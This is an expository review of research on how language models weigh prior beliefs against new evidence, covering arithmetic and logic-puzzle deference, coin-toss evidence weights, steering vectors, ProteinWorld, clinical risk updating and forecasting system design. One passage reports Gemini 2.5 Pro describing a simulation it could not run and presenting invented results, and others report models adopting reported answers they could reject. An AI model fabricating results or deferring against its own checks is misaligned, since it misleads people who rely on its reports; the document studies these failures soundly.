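A weight below one doesn't prove that a model breaks Bayes' rule. The estimate assumes that the shift doesn't depend on how plausible the model already found the reported answer, but a Bayesian's shift may depend on it. If a model expects users to make the same slips it would make itself, a plausible wrong answer from a user is weak evidence, because a mistaken user would be likely to give that answer. The shift is then smaller for answers the model already found plausible, so the measured weight falls below one even though the model is updating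 correctly. If this were the whole explanation, users would get lower weights than calculators, which rarely make human slips, but users get higher weights in the arithmetic results.

Noise in the earlier log odds can also lower the estimate, just as it lowers the Martingale Score. If the noise has a quarter as much variance as the real differences between answers, a true weight of one will be estimated as 0.8. Reducing the estimate to 0.2 would take far more noise.

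A second message provides a further test, because a low prior weight should then apply to whatever the first message established. Kawada and Kellis tested this with arithmetic. As the law predicts, a second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had, and later messages counted for more than earlier ones. A Bayesian who suspected that both messages had the same origin might also discount the second, but that suspicion alone wouldn't make the later one count for more. The law was less accurate for exact repeats, which it treats as new evidence but which had little effect on the models.

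### When a tool repeats the model's own mistake

Models often have a typical error on a problem, a wrong answer that they give more than any other. Kawada and Kellis identified these errors by sampling each model's answers many times, then had a tool or user report either the typical error or another wrong answer about as far from the truth. Gemma 4 31B accepted 65 per cent of its own typical errors but only 6 per cent of the other wrong answers. Across the nine models, the acceptance rate for typical errors ranged from 65 to 99 per cent. On most of these problems, the model had given its typical error a higher probability than the truth before seeing any report.

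This can be consistent with Bayes' rule, because a Bayesian is also easier to persuade of something it already finds likely. A prior weight nearer zero would weaken the effect. The mistake is to treat the tool as an independent check when it fails in the same places as the model. Suppose two tools are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, but only one makes Gemma's typical errors. At the acceptance rates above, Gemma would accept about ten times as many errors from that tool as from the other. Designers who test a model with a faulty tool should therefore have the tool return the model's most common mistakes instead of random numbers.

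No single level of trust suits every problem. In one range of problems that a model almost never solved alone, showing it a wrong answer close to the right one raised its accuracy from 0.4 to 15.6 per cent. On problems it always solved alone, showing it the same kind of wrong answer lowered its accuracy from 100 to 41 per cent. A rule that sets trust by the source alone does not account for this difference.

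### Adopting answers that the model can reject

The logic puzzles are hard to solve, but a solution is easy to check because a model only has to test each condition. Yet when a tool or user supplied a solution that broke at least one condition, each of the twelve models adopted it in 93 to 100 per cent of trials.

In separate conversations, Kawada and Kellis asked the models to judge the same bad solutions and let them write out their working. Eleven models rejected at least 90 per cent of them, and Llama 3.1 8B rejected 73 per cent. But when asked to solve the puzzle, the models adopted 93 to 100 per cent of the solutions they had rejected. Qwen3 32B adopted every bad solution, though it rejected all of them when asked to judge.

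The rejection rates alone don't prove that the models could tell good solutions from bad. This test contained only bad ones, so a model that called everything invalid would have scored 100 per cent. Another test gives better evidence. It asked about individual conditions and gave equal weight to those that held and those that didn't. Eleven models scored between 67 and 100 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 53, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

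The models also may not have checked the solutions they adopted. When they had to give a one-word verdict on a whole solution, ten of the twelve did no better than chance, so a model may have been able to identify a bad solution only after writing out a check. On physics and biology problems, the models could write up to 4,096 tokens of working before answering, but ten of them typically used no more than 33. Gemma 4 31B used more. On circuit problems, it adopted 93 per cent of wrong answers when it had to reply at once. When it could write out its working, it adopted 45 per cent in the third of cases where it wrote least and 21 per cent in the third where it wrote most. The length of Gemma's working was not fixed, so the cases where it wrote least may have differed from those where it wrote most in difficulty or in other ways.

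A model that can perform a check won't necessarily use it, so a designer can have the surrounding program request the check in a separate call and discard any answer that fails.

### How many observations a belief is worth

The prior weight applies to the odds between answers, but two beliefs with the same odds can rest on different amounts of evidence. The uniform-prior system gives heads a probability of 2/3 both after one head and after seven heads in ten tosses, but another toss would change the second estimate less.

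Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the prediction a belief gives now its content, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. To measure this evidence weight, they give a model some old tosses, add m new ones, and ask for a prediction. They vary the share of heads in each set and fit

prediction = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads)

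Here a and S are slopes, so this a is not the exponent a from the two-exponent form. The evidence weight is

w = m × a/S

For a Bayesian with a uniform prior, 64 old tosses and 16 new ones give these predictions:

| | 4 heads in 16 new tosses | 12 heads in 16 new tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 heads in 64 old tosses | 21/82 = 0.256 | 29/82 = 0.354 |
| 48 heads in 64 old tosses | 53/82 = 0.646 | 61/82 = 0.744 |

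Raising the old share of heads from 0.25 to 0.75 raises the prediction by 0.390, so the slope a is 0.780. The same change in the new share raises the prediction by 0.098, so the slope S is 0.195. The evidence weight w is 16 × 0.780/0.195 = 64, which matches the number of old tosses. If a model's slopes were 0.60 and 0.36 instead, its belief would count for only about 27 tosses. A model that pulls all its answers towards one half shrinks both slopes by the same factor, which leaves w unchanged.

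Li and colleagues presented 64 tosses either as a record, which lists every outcome, or as a summary, which gives the number of heads and tails. They asked for the prediction either as the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses or as the probability that the next toss lands heads. This table covers five of their nine open models. A Bayesian would have an evidence weight of 64 in every column.

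| Model | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models weighted 64 observations as if there were 20 to 53 when given a record, and 9 to 151 when given a summary. Larger models came no closer to 64. The weights were off by an average factor of 2.1 in the six models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest. However, the kind of error changed with size. In the three smallest models, a summary of 64 tosses often counted for little more than a summary of 8. In models of around 30 billion parameters, the weight changed with the stated number of tosses, and two of these models gave that number too much weight.

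Layout also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B's prediction for the next outcome moved towards 16 new tosses when they appeared on their own line, but didn't change when the same tosses continued the line of old ones.

These errors affect any system that replaces a long conversation with a summary to save space. The summary can preserve the model's current prediction but cause that prediction to change too much or too little when new evidence arrives. In one test, Li and colleagues matched records and summaries that produced the same estimate for the next toss, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far with the summary as with the record, while in Qwen3.8 27B it moved 2.5 times as far with the record as with the summary. Because the error can go either way, multiplying by a single constant won't correct it.

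Letting the model reason first did correct it. In three models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, 64 observations were worth 58 to 67 in either form. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the totals. They also followed their own miscounts. In the 183 cases where Qwen3.8 27B's written count led to a different answer from the true count, it used the written count 179 times. Counting a long record typically took between about 1,900 and 11,000 tokens.

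Some newer proprietary models did well without long reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 4 Argon gave 64 observations the weight of 58 to 64. Claude Opus 5.5 gave them the weight of 66, though its reasoning can't be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave a record the weight of 67 to 72 observations, but a summary the weight of only 39 to 49. Outsiders can see only these models' replies, so they can't tell whether a hidden calculation counted the observations.

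### Installing a belief without its evidence

Engineers can also change a model's belief by steering, which means adding a vector to its internal activity. Li and colleagues built a vector from the difference between a network's activity after records with 75 per cent heads and its activity after records with 25 per cent. They added it once, at the end of a record of 16 tosses. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, this changed the prediction about as much as a real difference between records would have.

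Most of the installed belief disappeared once new evidence arrived. After 16 new tosses, at most 12 per cent of the change remained in Llama and at most 24 per cent in Qwen, whereas a real record kept 42 and 43 per cent of its effect, respectively. The change survived a passage of the same length about a town library, so the extra text alone didn't cause the loss. Checking only the next prediction would have made the steering look successful.

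Qwen3.8 27B kept the installed belief at least as well as one formed from a real record, retaining 34 to 61 per cent of it after 16 tosses, compared with 29 per cent for the real record. Most of its layers carry a running state forward, while the two smaller models attend to the earlier text in every layer. This difference may explain why the belief lasted, but Qwen3.8 is also newer, and the study had no other model that could separate the two explanations.

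Li and colleagues then tried to install the evidence's weight instead of its content, using the difference in activity between records of 64 tosses and records of 8. When they added this difference to Llama's activity on a short record, the record's evidence weight stayed at 3 to 5, compared with 17 for a long record. The method also failed in Qwen3.8 27B.

They think the models estimate the amount of evidence afresh from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a count. In a test that supports this, they hid the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from everything that came after the record. Llama had already processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view, so a stored count could have survived, but the evidence weight fell from 14 to 4.

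### A strong prior and balanced evidence

A designer who doesn't trust a model to weigh its own prior can do the weighing outside it. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, did this in a system that searches data sets for findings that would surprise a language model. The system asks the model n times whether a hypothesis is true, runs an experiment, and asks n more times with the results in the prompt. It then treats every answer as a coin toss and starts from a uniform prior, so the final belief is

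(1 + yes answers before + yes answers after) / (2 + 2n)

If all 30 answers were yes before the experiment and 15 of 30 were yes after it, the belief would be 46/62, or 0.74.

In a diagnostic that combined a strong prior with balanced evidence, the model's own belief reportedly ended at 0.51, while an explicit Bayesian update gave 0.74. The prior had almost no effect on the model's final belief, as would happen in a system with a prior weight near zero.

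The right answer depends on what "balanced" means. If the evidence is like a run of coin tosses that are half heads, it should pull a high estimate part of the way towards one half. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1:1 for a hypothesis that is either true or false, it should leave the belief unchanged. Under either reading, an answer of 0.51 gives the prior too little weight.

Adding up the answers can count the prior twice, because the second set comes from the same model and may still reflect its prior. Suppose an experiment is irrelevant and the model answers yes 30 times before seeing the result and 30 times after. The calculated belief rises from 31/32 to 61/62, although the model has learned nothing. The method is safest when the second set of answers reflects only the evidence, and a designer would have to test whether it does.

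### A separate rule or a pattern in the answers

The prior weight and the evidence weight are slopes fitted to a model's outputs. A slope can describe the model's behaviour accurately without corresponding to any setting inside the network.

We can compare the two measures using the two exponents. If a system raises its old evidence to one power and its new evidence to another, 64 old tosses count as much as 64 new tosses multiplied by the ratio of the old exponent to the new one. A record that counts as 20 to 53 new tosses therefore implies a ratio between 0.31 and 0.83, which overlaps with the prior weights from arithmetic. But when Qwen3.8 27B predicts the next hundred tosses, its ratio is 0.6 for a record and 2.4 for a summary, so no single pair of exponents describes both.

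Each study also leaves one exponent unknown. Li and colleagues measure only the ratio, so a low value could mean that the model underweights old evidence or overweights new evidence. Kawada and Kellis isolate the prior weight, but they don't know how much reliability the model assigns to a calculator, so they can't tell whether the shift is too large.

Experiments inside the networks give some support to the idea that the prior and the evidence are separate. In Llama 3.1 8B, Kawada and Kellis blocked later parts of the text from drawing on the reported answer in layers 20 to 28, and the probability of the model's typical error returned close to its level without a report. The earlier belief had survived, and the report had affected the answer through a route that could be blocked. The experiment separates the two inputs, but it doesn't identify anything that determines how much each one counts.

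Finding relevant information inside a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. A wrong sum can often be rejected from its last digit alone, and a simple probe could tell from Llama's internal activity whether a reported answer's last digit was right. Pushing the activity along the probe's direction didn't change Llama's answers. The same intervention in Gemma 4 E4B raised its acceptance of reported answers from 37 to 53 per cent. Llama represented whether the digit was right at least as clearly as Gemma did, but didn't use that information.

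The best evidence for a separate update rule would be a change inside the network that altered a belief's weight but not its content. Li and colleagues tried to add weight in this way and failed, which fits their view that the weight comes from rereading the text. But they tried only one kind of vector, and only on coin tosses, so they could have missed a more complicated mechanism.

A designer can use the measured weights without settling this question, as long as the test uses the same model, source, format and wording as the finished system. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gives its earlier odds a weight of 0.64 on arithmetic but 0.17 on logic puzzles, so a weight measured on arithmetic would be wrong for logic puzzles.

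## Comparing updates with a known correct answer

A fitted weight describes how much a model's earlier belief counts, but not whether its final belief is right. A tester can check that by stating the prior and the likelihoods in the task, so that Bayes' rule gives a single correct posterior. For real patients or experiments, nobody knows the likelihoods, so the tester has to compare the model's probabilities with outcomes or expert judgement.

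### Coins with a known bias

In early 2025, Gupta and colleagues compared small open models with exact Bayesian updating on coin tosses. Before seeing any tosses, every model favoured heads. Base models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing the models tosses worked better than stating the bias. Three tosses brought the predictions noticeably closer to the true bias, although a hundred didn't close the gap completely.

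To study the updates, the researchers showed the models 50 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time, then 50 tosses of one that lands heads 25 per cent of the time. They fitted a rule that keeps counts of heads and tails and multiplies both by a factor γ before adding each new toss. With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating for a fixed coin. The best fits ranged from 0.31 for one version of Gemma 2 2B to 0.91 for one version of Mistral 7B. At 0.91, the two counts together level off at about 11 tosses, however many more the model sees, and at 0.31 they level off at about one and a half.

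Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight, which fits only the upper end of that range. They blame bad priors for most errors, which is plausible for the first few predictions. But a bad prior matters less with every toss, while a γ below one limits what a model can learn from any number of tosses. However, the coin changed halfway through, and a Bayesian who suspected this would also have discounted old tosses. The fits therefore don't show how much these models forget when a coin stays the same.

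In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) sent coin tosses one message at a time to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50 per cent, and the larger models' predictions often went too far towards 0 or 100. Part of the overshoot may come from the question, which asked the model to predict the next flip and offered heads and tails as answers. The best guess for a coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time is always heads, so a model could put nearly all its probability on heads without misjudging the coin. The smaller models also gave visibly different predictions when they received the same tosses in a single message.

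In another task, the models had to work out which of four types of film viewer had given a series of ratings, then predict that viewer's rating of one more film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predictions weren't reliably better. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates agreed less and less with Bayesian ones as an interaction went on.

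### Proteins that don't exist

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Linus Filbry, Luckeciano Melo and Yarin Gal used a harder test called ProteinWorld. A program generates eight fictional classes of protein, eight attributes and six experiments, so no model can have memorized the answers. The prompt gives the prior over the classes, how each attribute is distributed within each class, and the results so far. The model must return a probability for every class. In the simple version, each attribute follows a normal distribution and each experiment reveals one attribute exactly, so a short formula gives the posterior.

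In a small example with four proteins, an experiment measures one attribute as −1.47. This value has a probability density of 0.354 for Xylocorein, about 0.012 for Nebulase, and almost zero for the other two. With a uniform prior, the posterior is 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. Gemma 4 31B, answering immediately, gave 0.643 and 0.357. It chose the right protein but underweighted the evidence, giving odds of 1.8:1 instead of 29:1. When it could reason first, it calculated each density and gave the exact posterior.

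Filbry and colleagues ran 40 trials with up to six experiments each, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact posterior and the model's. They tested Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 35B. Without reasoning, all five failed to match even these simple posteriors. The errors also led the models to choose worse experiments. By the end, every model gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments.

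The three newer models, the two Gemmas and Qwen 3.6, can also reason before they answer. When they did, their divergence stayed close to zero, and Gemma 4 31B matched the exact Bayesian at finding the right protein. But the models often used thousands of tokens to recheck an answer that was already correct, which uses a lot of compute in a system that updates after every experiment.

In the hard version, attributes depend on one another in nonlinear ways and the experiments are noisy. No formula gives the posterior, so the reference answer comes from a simulation. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model tested with access to code, after two experiments in a four-protein example.

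| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

Gemini correctly chose simulation as the method, but it had no way to run one, so it described the sampling and reported invented results. When the prompt prohibited simulation, Gemini often replaced distributions with their averages and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42 per cent chance, a mistake that a system that conditionalizes can never undo. With access to Python, it wrote a program that drew a million samples per protein, and its answers came within 0.014 of the reference.

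Not every model invents a program's output. Gemma 4 31B recognized that it couldn't run code and went straight to an approximation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already an old model when the paper appeared in October 2026, so its success with code is more informative than its failure without it.

### Guessing an animal in twenty questions

ProteinWorld gives the model every likelihood, which real problems rarely do. Filbry and colleagues also used 20 Questions, in which a model tries to identify one of 40 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. No table of correct likelihoods exists for this game, so they took the likelihoods from the model itself.

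Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a yes answer to "Does it swim?" for an otter and 0.30 for a brown bear. For "Is it smaller than a person?", the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05. If both answers are yes, multiplying these likelihoods gives odds of 57:1 for the otter. The researchers compared beliefs calculated this way with the model's own judgement of how well each animal fitted all the answers together.

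The result therefore measures consistency, not accuracy. All three newer models were much more consistent when they used reasoning, and Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Part of the improvement may come from a change in measurement, because the researchers read the non-reasoning models' probabilities from the next word but asked the reasoning models to state a number.

### The same question in a new conversation

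In all these tasks, the model has the whole history in front of it when it answers. Filbry and colleagues also looked for Dutch books between answers given in separate conversations. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B about future events, using ten scenarios for each of three rules:

- the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 per cent;
- reaching a higher threshold can't be more probable than reaching a lower one;
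- two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability.

The table shows answers from Gemini that break each rule, and what a bookie could win from it using $100 tickets.

| First event | Answer | Second event | Answer | Sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election | 50% | Someone who isn't a Democrat wins | 55% | $5 |
| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 | 60% | Russia controls at least 75% | 80% | At least $20 |
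| Conflict between India and Pakistan causes at least 1,000 deaths before 2027 | 3% | The death toll reaches four figures before 2027 | 10% | $7 |

In the Donbass case, the bookie buys a ticket on the 70 per cent threshold from the model for $60 and sells the model a ticket on the 75 per cent threshold for $80. If Russia passes both thresholds or neither, the model loses $20. If Russia passes only the lower one, the model loses $120.

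Across separate conversations, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, Gemini broke them in 10 per cent of scenarios and Gemma in one of 30. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models know the rules but have no lasting set of beliefs that they use across conversations.

The test counts any difference between two answers as a failure, and the models' answers varied somewhat at random, so a model could fail the third rule even when asked an identical question twice. Some pairs also don't match exactly, such as when a court blocks a voting rule temporarily without striking it down. But gaps like the one between 60 and 80 per cent are large enough to matter to anyone relying on the answers. The good results within a conversation may be easier to achieve than they look, because a model that has just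 answered 50 per cent only has to subtract that from 100 to be consistent.

### Patients whose condition changes

Doctors would often consult a model again as a patient's condition changed, and each new request might include the model's previous estimate. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested this with the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. A model estimated each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within the next 24 hours, up to four times in the first day. Half of the patients later needed one.

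Most of the experiments used Qwen3 8B. When it received its previous estimate along with the current data, its error rose in 46 per cent of cases and fell in 30 per cent. The average error rose in all eight models tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

They then changed the breathing measurements and kept the earlier estimate fixed. The table gives the average change in estimated risk, in percentage points.

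| Strength of the change | Worsening signs | Improving signs |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 | −11.7 |
| Moderate | +30.9 | −18.7 |
| Strong | +45.2 | −25.6 |

Qwen moved its estimate in the right direction in at least 87 per cent of cases, and nearly always moved it further when the signs changed more. But worsening signs had more effect than improving ones. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because an estimate of 30 per cent can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each shift in the estimate by the largest shift possible in that direction. After this adjustment, worsening signs still had more effect than improving ones when the change was moderate or strong, but slightly less when it was subtle.

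Even with that adjustment, equally strong evidence for and against doesn't change a Bayesian's estimate equally. Evidence of 4:1 for needing a ventilator raises a risk of 20 per cent to 50, which is 38 per cent of the distance to 100. Equally strong evidence against lowers it to about 6, which is 71 per cent of the distance to zero. A Bayesian would therefore seem more responsive to good news about low-risk patients. For strong changes, Qwen responded more to bad news even among the patients with the lowest earlier estimates, so it probably did treat worsening signs as stronger evidence. This may not be a mistake, because a sharp fall in oxygen could be more informative than a sharp rise. The experiment didn't measure how much each would change a patient's real risk.

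The other experiment gives clearer evidence of a fault. With the patient's data fixed, changing the supplied earlier estimate from 10 to 90 per cent raised the new estimate by 26 points. A prior should affect a posterior if it carries information that the new evidence lacks. But the current data summarized the preceding 24 hours, and every estimate was made within 24 hours of the patient entering intensive care. The summary therefore already covered nearly everything a genuine earlier estimate would have been based on, so that estimate should have had almost no further effect. Using it to adjust the new estimate counts the same evidence twice.

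Telling Qwen to consider the current evidence first, or warning it that the earlier estimate might be wrong, reduced the pull by less than 1.5 points and didn't reduce the error. Zeng and Zhang also tried a rule outside the model. It kept the estimate influenced by the earlier one only if the patient's measurements had clearly moved in the same direction, and otherwise used an estimate made from the current data alone. A version that required stronger agreement kept only 5.6 per cent of the influenced estimates. Its average error was about the same as that of ignoring earlier estimates, so a designer could simply ignore them.

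These results come from a model that forecast poorly. Qwen's estimates barely separated patients who would soon need a ventilator from those who wouldn't. Even without the earlier estimate, its Brier score (the average squared error) was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time. A model that predicts well might handle its own earlier estimates better.

### Scientific findings judged by later results

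Researchers can also use outcomes to check whether a model gives each finding the right weight. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built a test from published data on drugs, gene editing and human genetics. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in a certain type of cancer cell. The model receives up to 16 related findings, one at a time, and after each gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers withhold the result of the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly. Half of the hypotheses are true.

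Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could often tell which hypotheses were more likely, but their Brier scores were no better than those of a forecaster that always answers 50 per cent. This was mainly because they gave hypotheses too low a probability overall. Telling them that half of the hypotheses were true helped a little, but made them worse at ranking hypotheses.

To separate updates from the starting belief, Igoe and colleagues compared cases in which a model began with similar probabilities. They measured how much more often a hypothesis turned out true after a large upward update than after almost no update. The result is a slope, β, which should equal one. If a model multiplies the odds by 10 after seeing a finding, the correct factor, judged by the outcomes, is 10^β, or about 3.2 when β = 0.5. A slope below one therefore means that the updates are too large. When Imran and colleagues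 compared models' updates with the models' own likelihoods, a low slope instead meant that updates were too small.

Every model had an estimated β below one. The lowest was 0.13, for Qwen3 30B without reasoning. When this model multiplied the odds by 10, the outcomes justified a factor of only about 1.35. The highest was 0.89, for a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained to state probabilities with a low Brier score. The data for that version are also consistent with a β of one. The β values for Claude and GPT fell between 0.13 and 0.89.

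Noise in the stated probabilities may account for part of the overreaction, since it lowers β just as it lowers the Martingale Score. Whatever the cause, the person using the answers still needs to discount the updates. Multiplying each change in log odds by β would give updates the right size on average. This is the same as raising the likelihood ratio to the power β, so β is a learning rate fitted to outcomes.

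A model can forecast well and still update by the wrong amount. Another trained version, which gives a probability through a separate output instead of stating it in words, had the best Brier score at 0.177, but its β was only 0.41. It also gave more weight to early findings than the other trained models did. A designer who plans to use the model's final probability might choose this version, while one who plans to combine its individual updates would do better with the version whose β was 0.89.

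Biologists also ranked the types of finding by relevance, and the researchers compared this ranking with how strongly the models reacted to each type. Even the version whose updates were closest to the correct size followed the ranking only loosely, with rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. For the drug data, Claude gave more weight to genome-wide summaries than to specific measurements that the biologists considered more relevant.

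### Choosing who does the updating

A designer can leave the update to the model, have it write out counts or likelihoods first, or keep the belief outside the model and update it with code. *BED-LLM* (2025) takes the last approach. In 20 Questions, the model suggests animals and questions, and estimates how likely each answer would be for each animal. A program does everything else, including removing animals that don't fit the answers and choosing the most informative question.

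Filbry and colleagues compared BED-LLM with a prompt that told a model to carry out the whole procedure internally. With three recent reasoning models, prompting identified the animal as often as BED-LLM did, and sometimes more often. They conclude that strict frameworks of this kind may no longer be necessary.

The comparison supports a narrower claim because it covers one game, played within one conversation, and measures correct guesses rather than accurate probabilities. A model can often name the right animal even when its probabilities are too high or too low, as Gemma did with Xylocorein. The ProteinWorld results are stronger evidence that models can do the calculation, but the prompt supplied every likelihood, and on the hard version the model succeeded by using code for the arithmetic. The inconsistencies between conversations remain, and a research project that lasts months won't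 fit into one. Filbry and colleagues accept this, and recommend letting the model update with reasoning and tools while the system keeps an explicit record of its beliefs.

The record can take different forms. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues for keeping a probability distribution outside the model, where people can audit it, instead of having the model describe its uncertainty in a paragraph. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) used something in between. His system searches the web to forecast real events, and at each step the model rewrites a short record containing a probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions.

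On 400 forecasting questions, adding this record raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 70.2 to 73.2 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 70.3 to 72.2, on a scale where answering 50 per cent scores 50. GPT-5.4's score fell slightly. Part of the benefit may be stability, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts on questions from prediction markets varied about a third as much from run to run when it kept a record.

Murphy also tried updating the probability by Bayes' rule, using likelihoods that the model supplied. The forecasts were less accurate than when the model chose the new probability itself. Code guarantees that the likelihoods are combined correctly, but it also compounds any error in them. If a model reports a likelihood ratio of 10:1 for findings that deserve 1.35:1, three such findings multiply the odds by 1,000 instead of about 2.5. A model that sets its own probability can choose a less extreme one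 when the total looks too extreme.

The system also has to decide which past evidence the model sees, regardless of what does the updating. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) studied this in AUTODISCOVERY, the system that looks for findings that would surprise a language model. The original system did not use its earlier discoveries, so it could count much the same finding as surprising twice. Neuroscientists and social scientists reviewed samples of its surprising hypotheses and judged that earlier findings would have been informative for 30 and 25 per cent of them, respectively.

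Showing the model the 25 most similar earlier findings removed about 32 of 85 surprises per run, because its belief before the experiment was closer to its belief afterwards. Showing it every earlier finding removed only 28 and, in longer runs, used more than eight times as many tokens. Surprises were measured against the model's own later belief, so apart from the experts' review, the study shows that retrieval made beliefs more stable, but not that it made them more accurate.

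Whether the model or code should do the updating depends on where the likelihoods come from. If someone can write them down, as in ProteinWorld, code should do the updating, and the model can write that code. If the evidence is a list of similar observations, it may be enough to have the model write out the counts, which corrected the evidence weights in the coin experiments. A designer who can build a teacher for a similar task could also use Bayesian teaching.

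For evidence that only the model can interpret, such as a scientific paper, the system can ask the model for a likelihood ratio and use past outcomes to correct the ratio's strength. It should not show the model the current belief, which might influence the ratio and so be counted twice. The system should record each piece of evidence with its ratio, as well as the latest probability, so that a program can recalculate the belief if the ratios turn out to be overstated.
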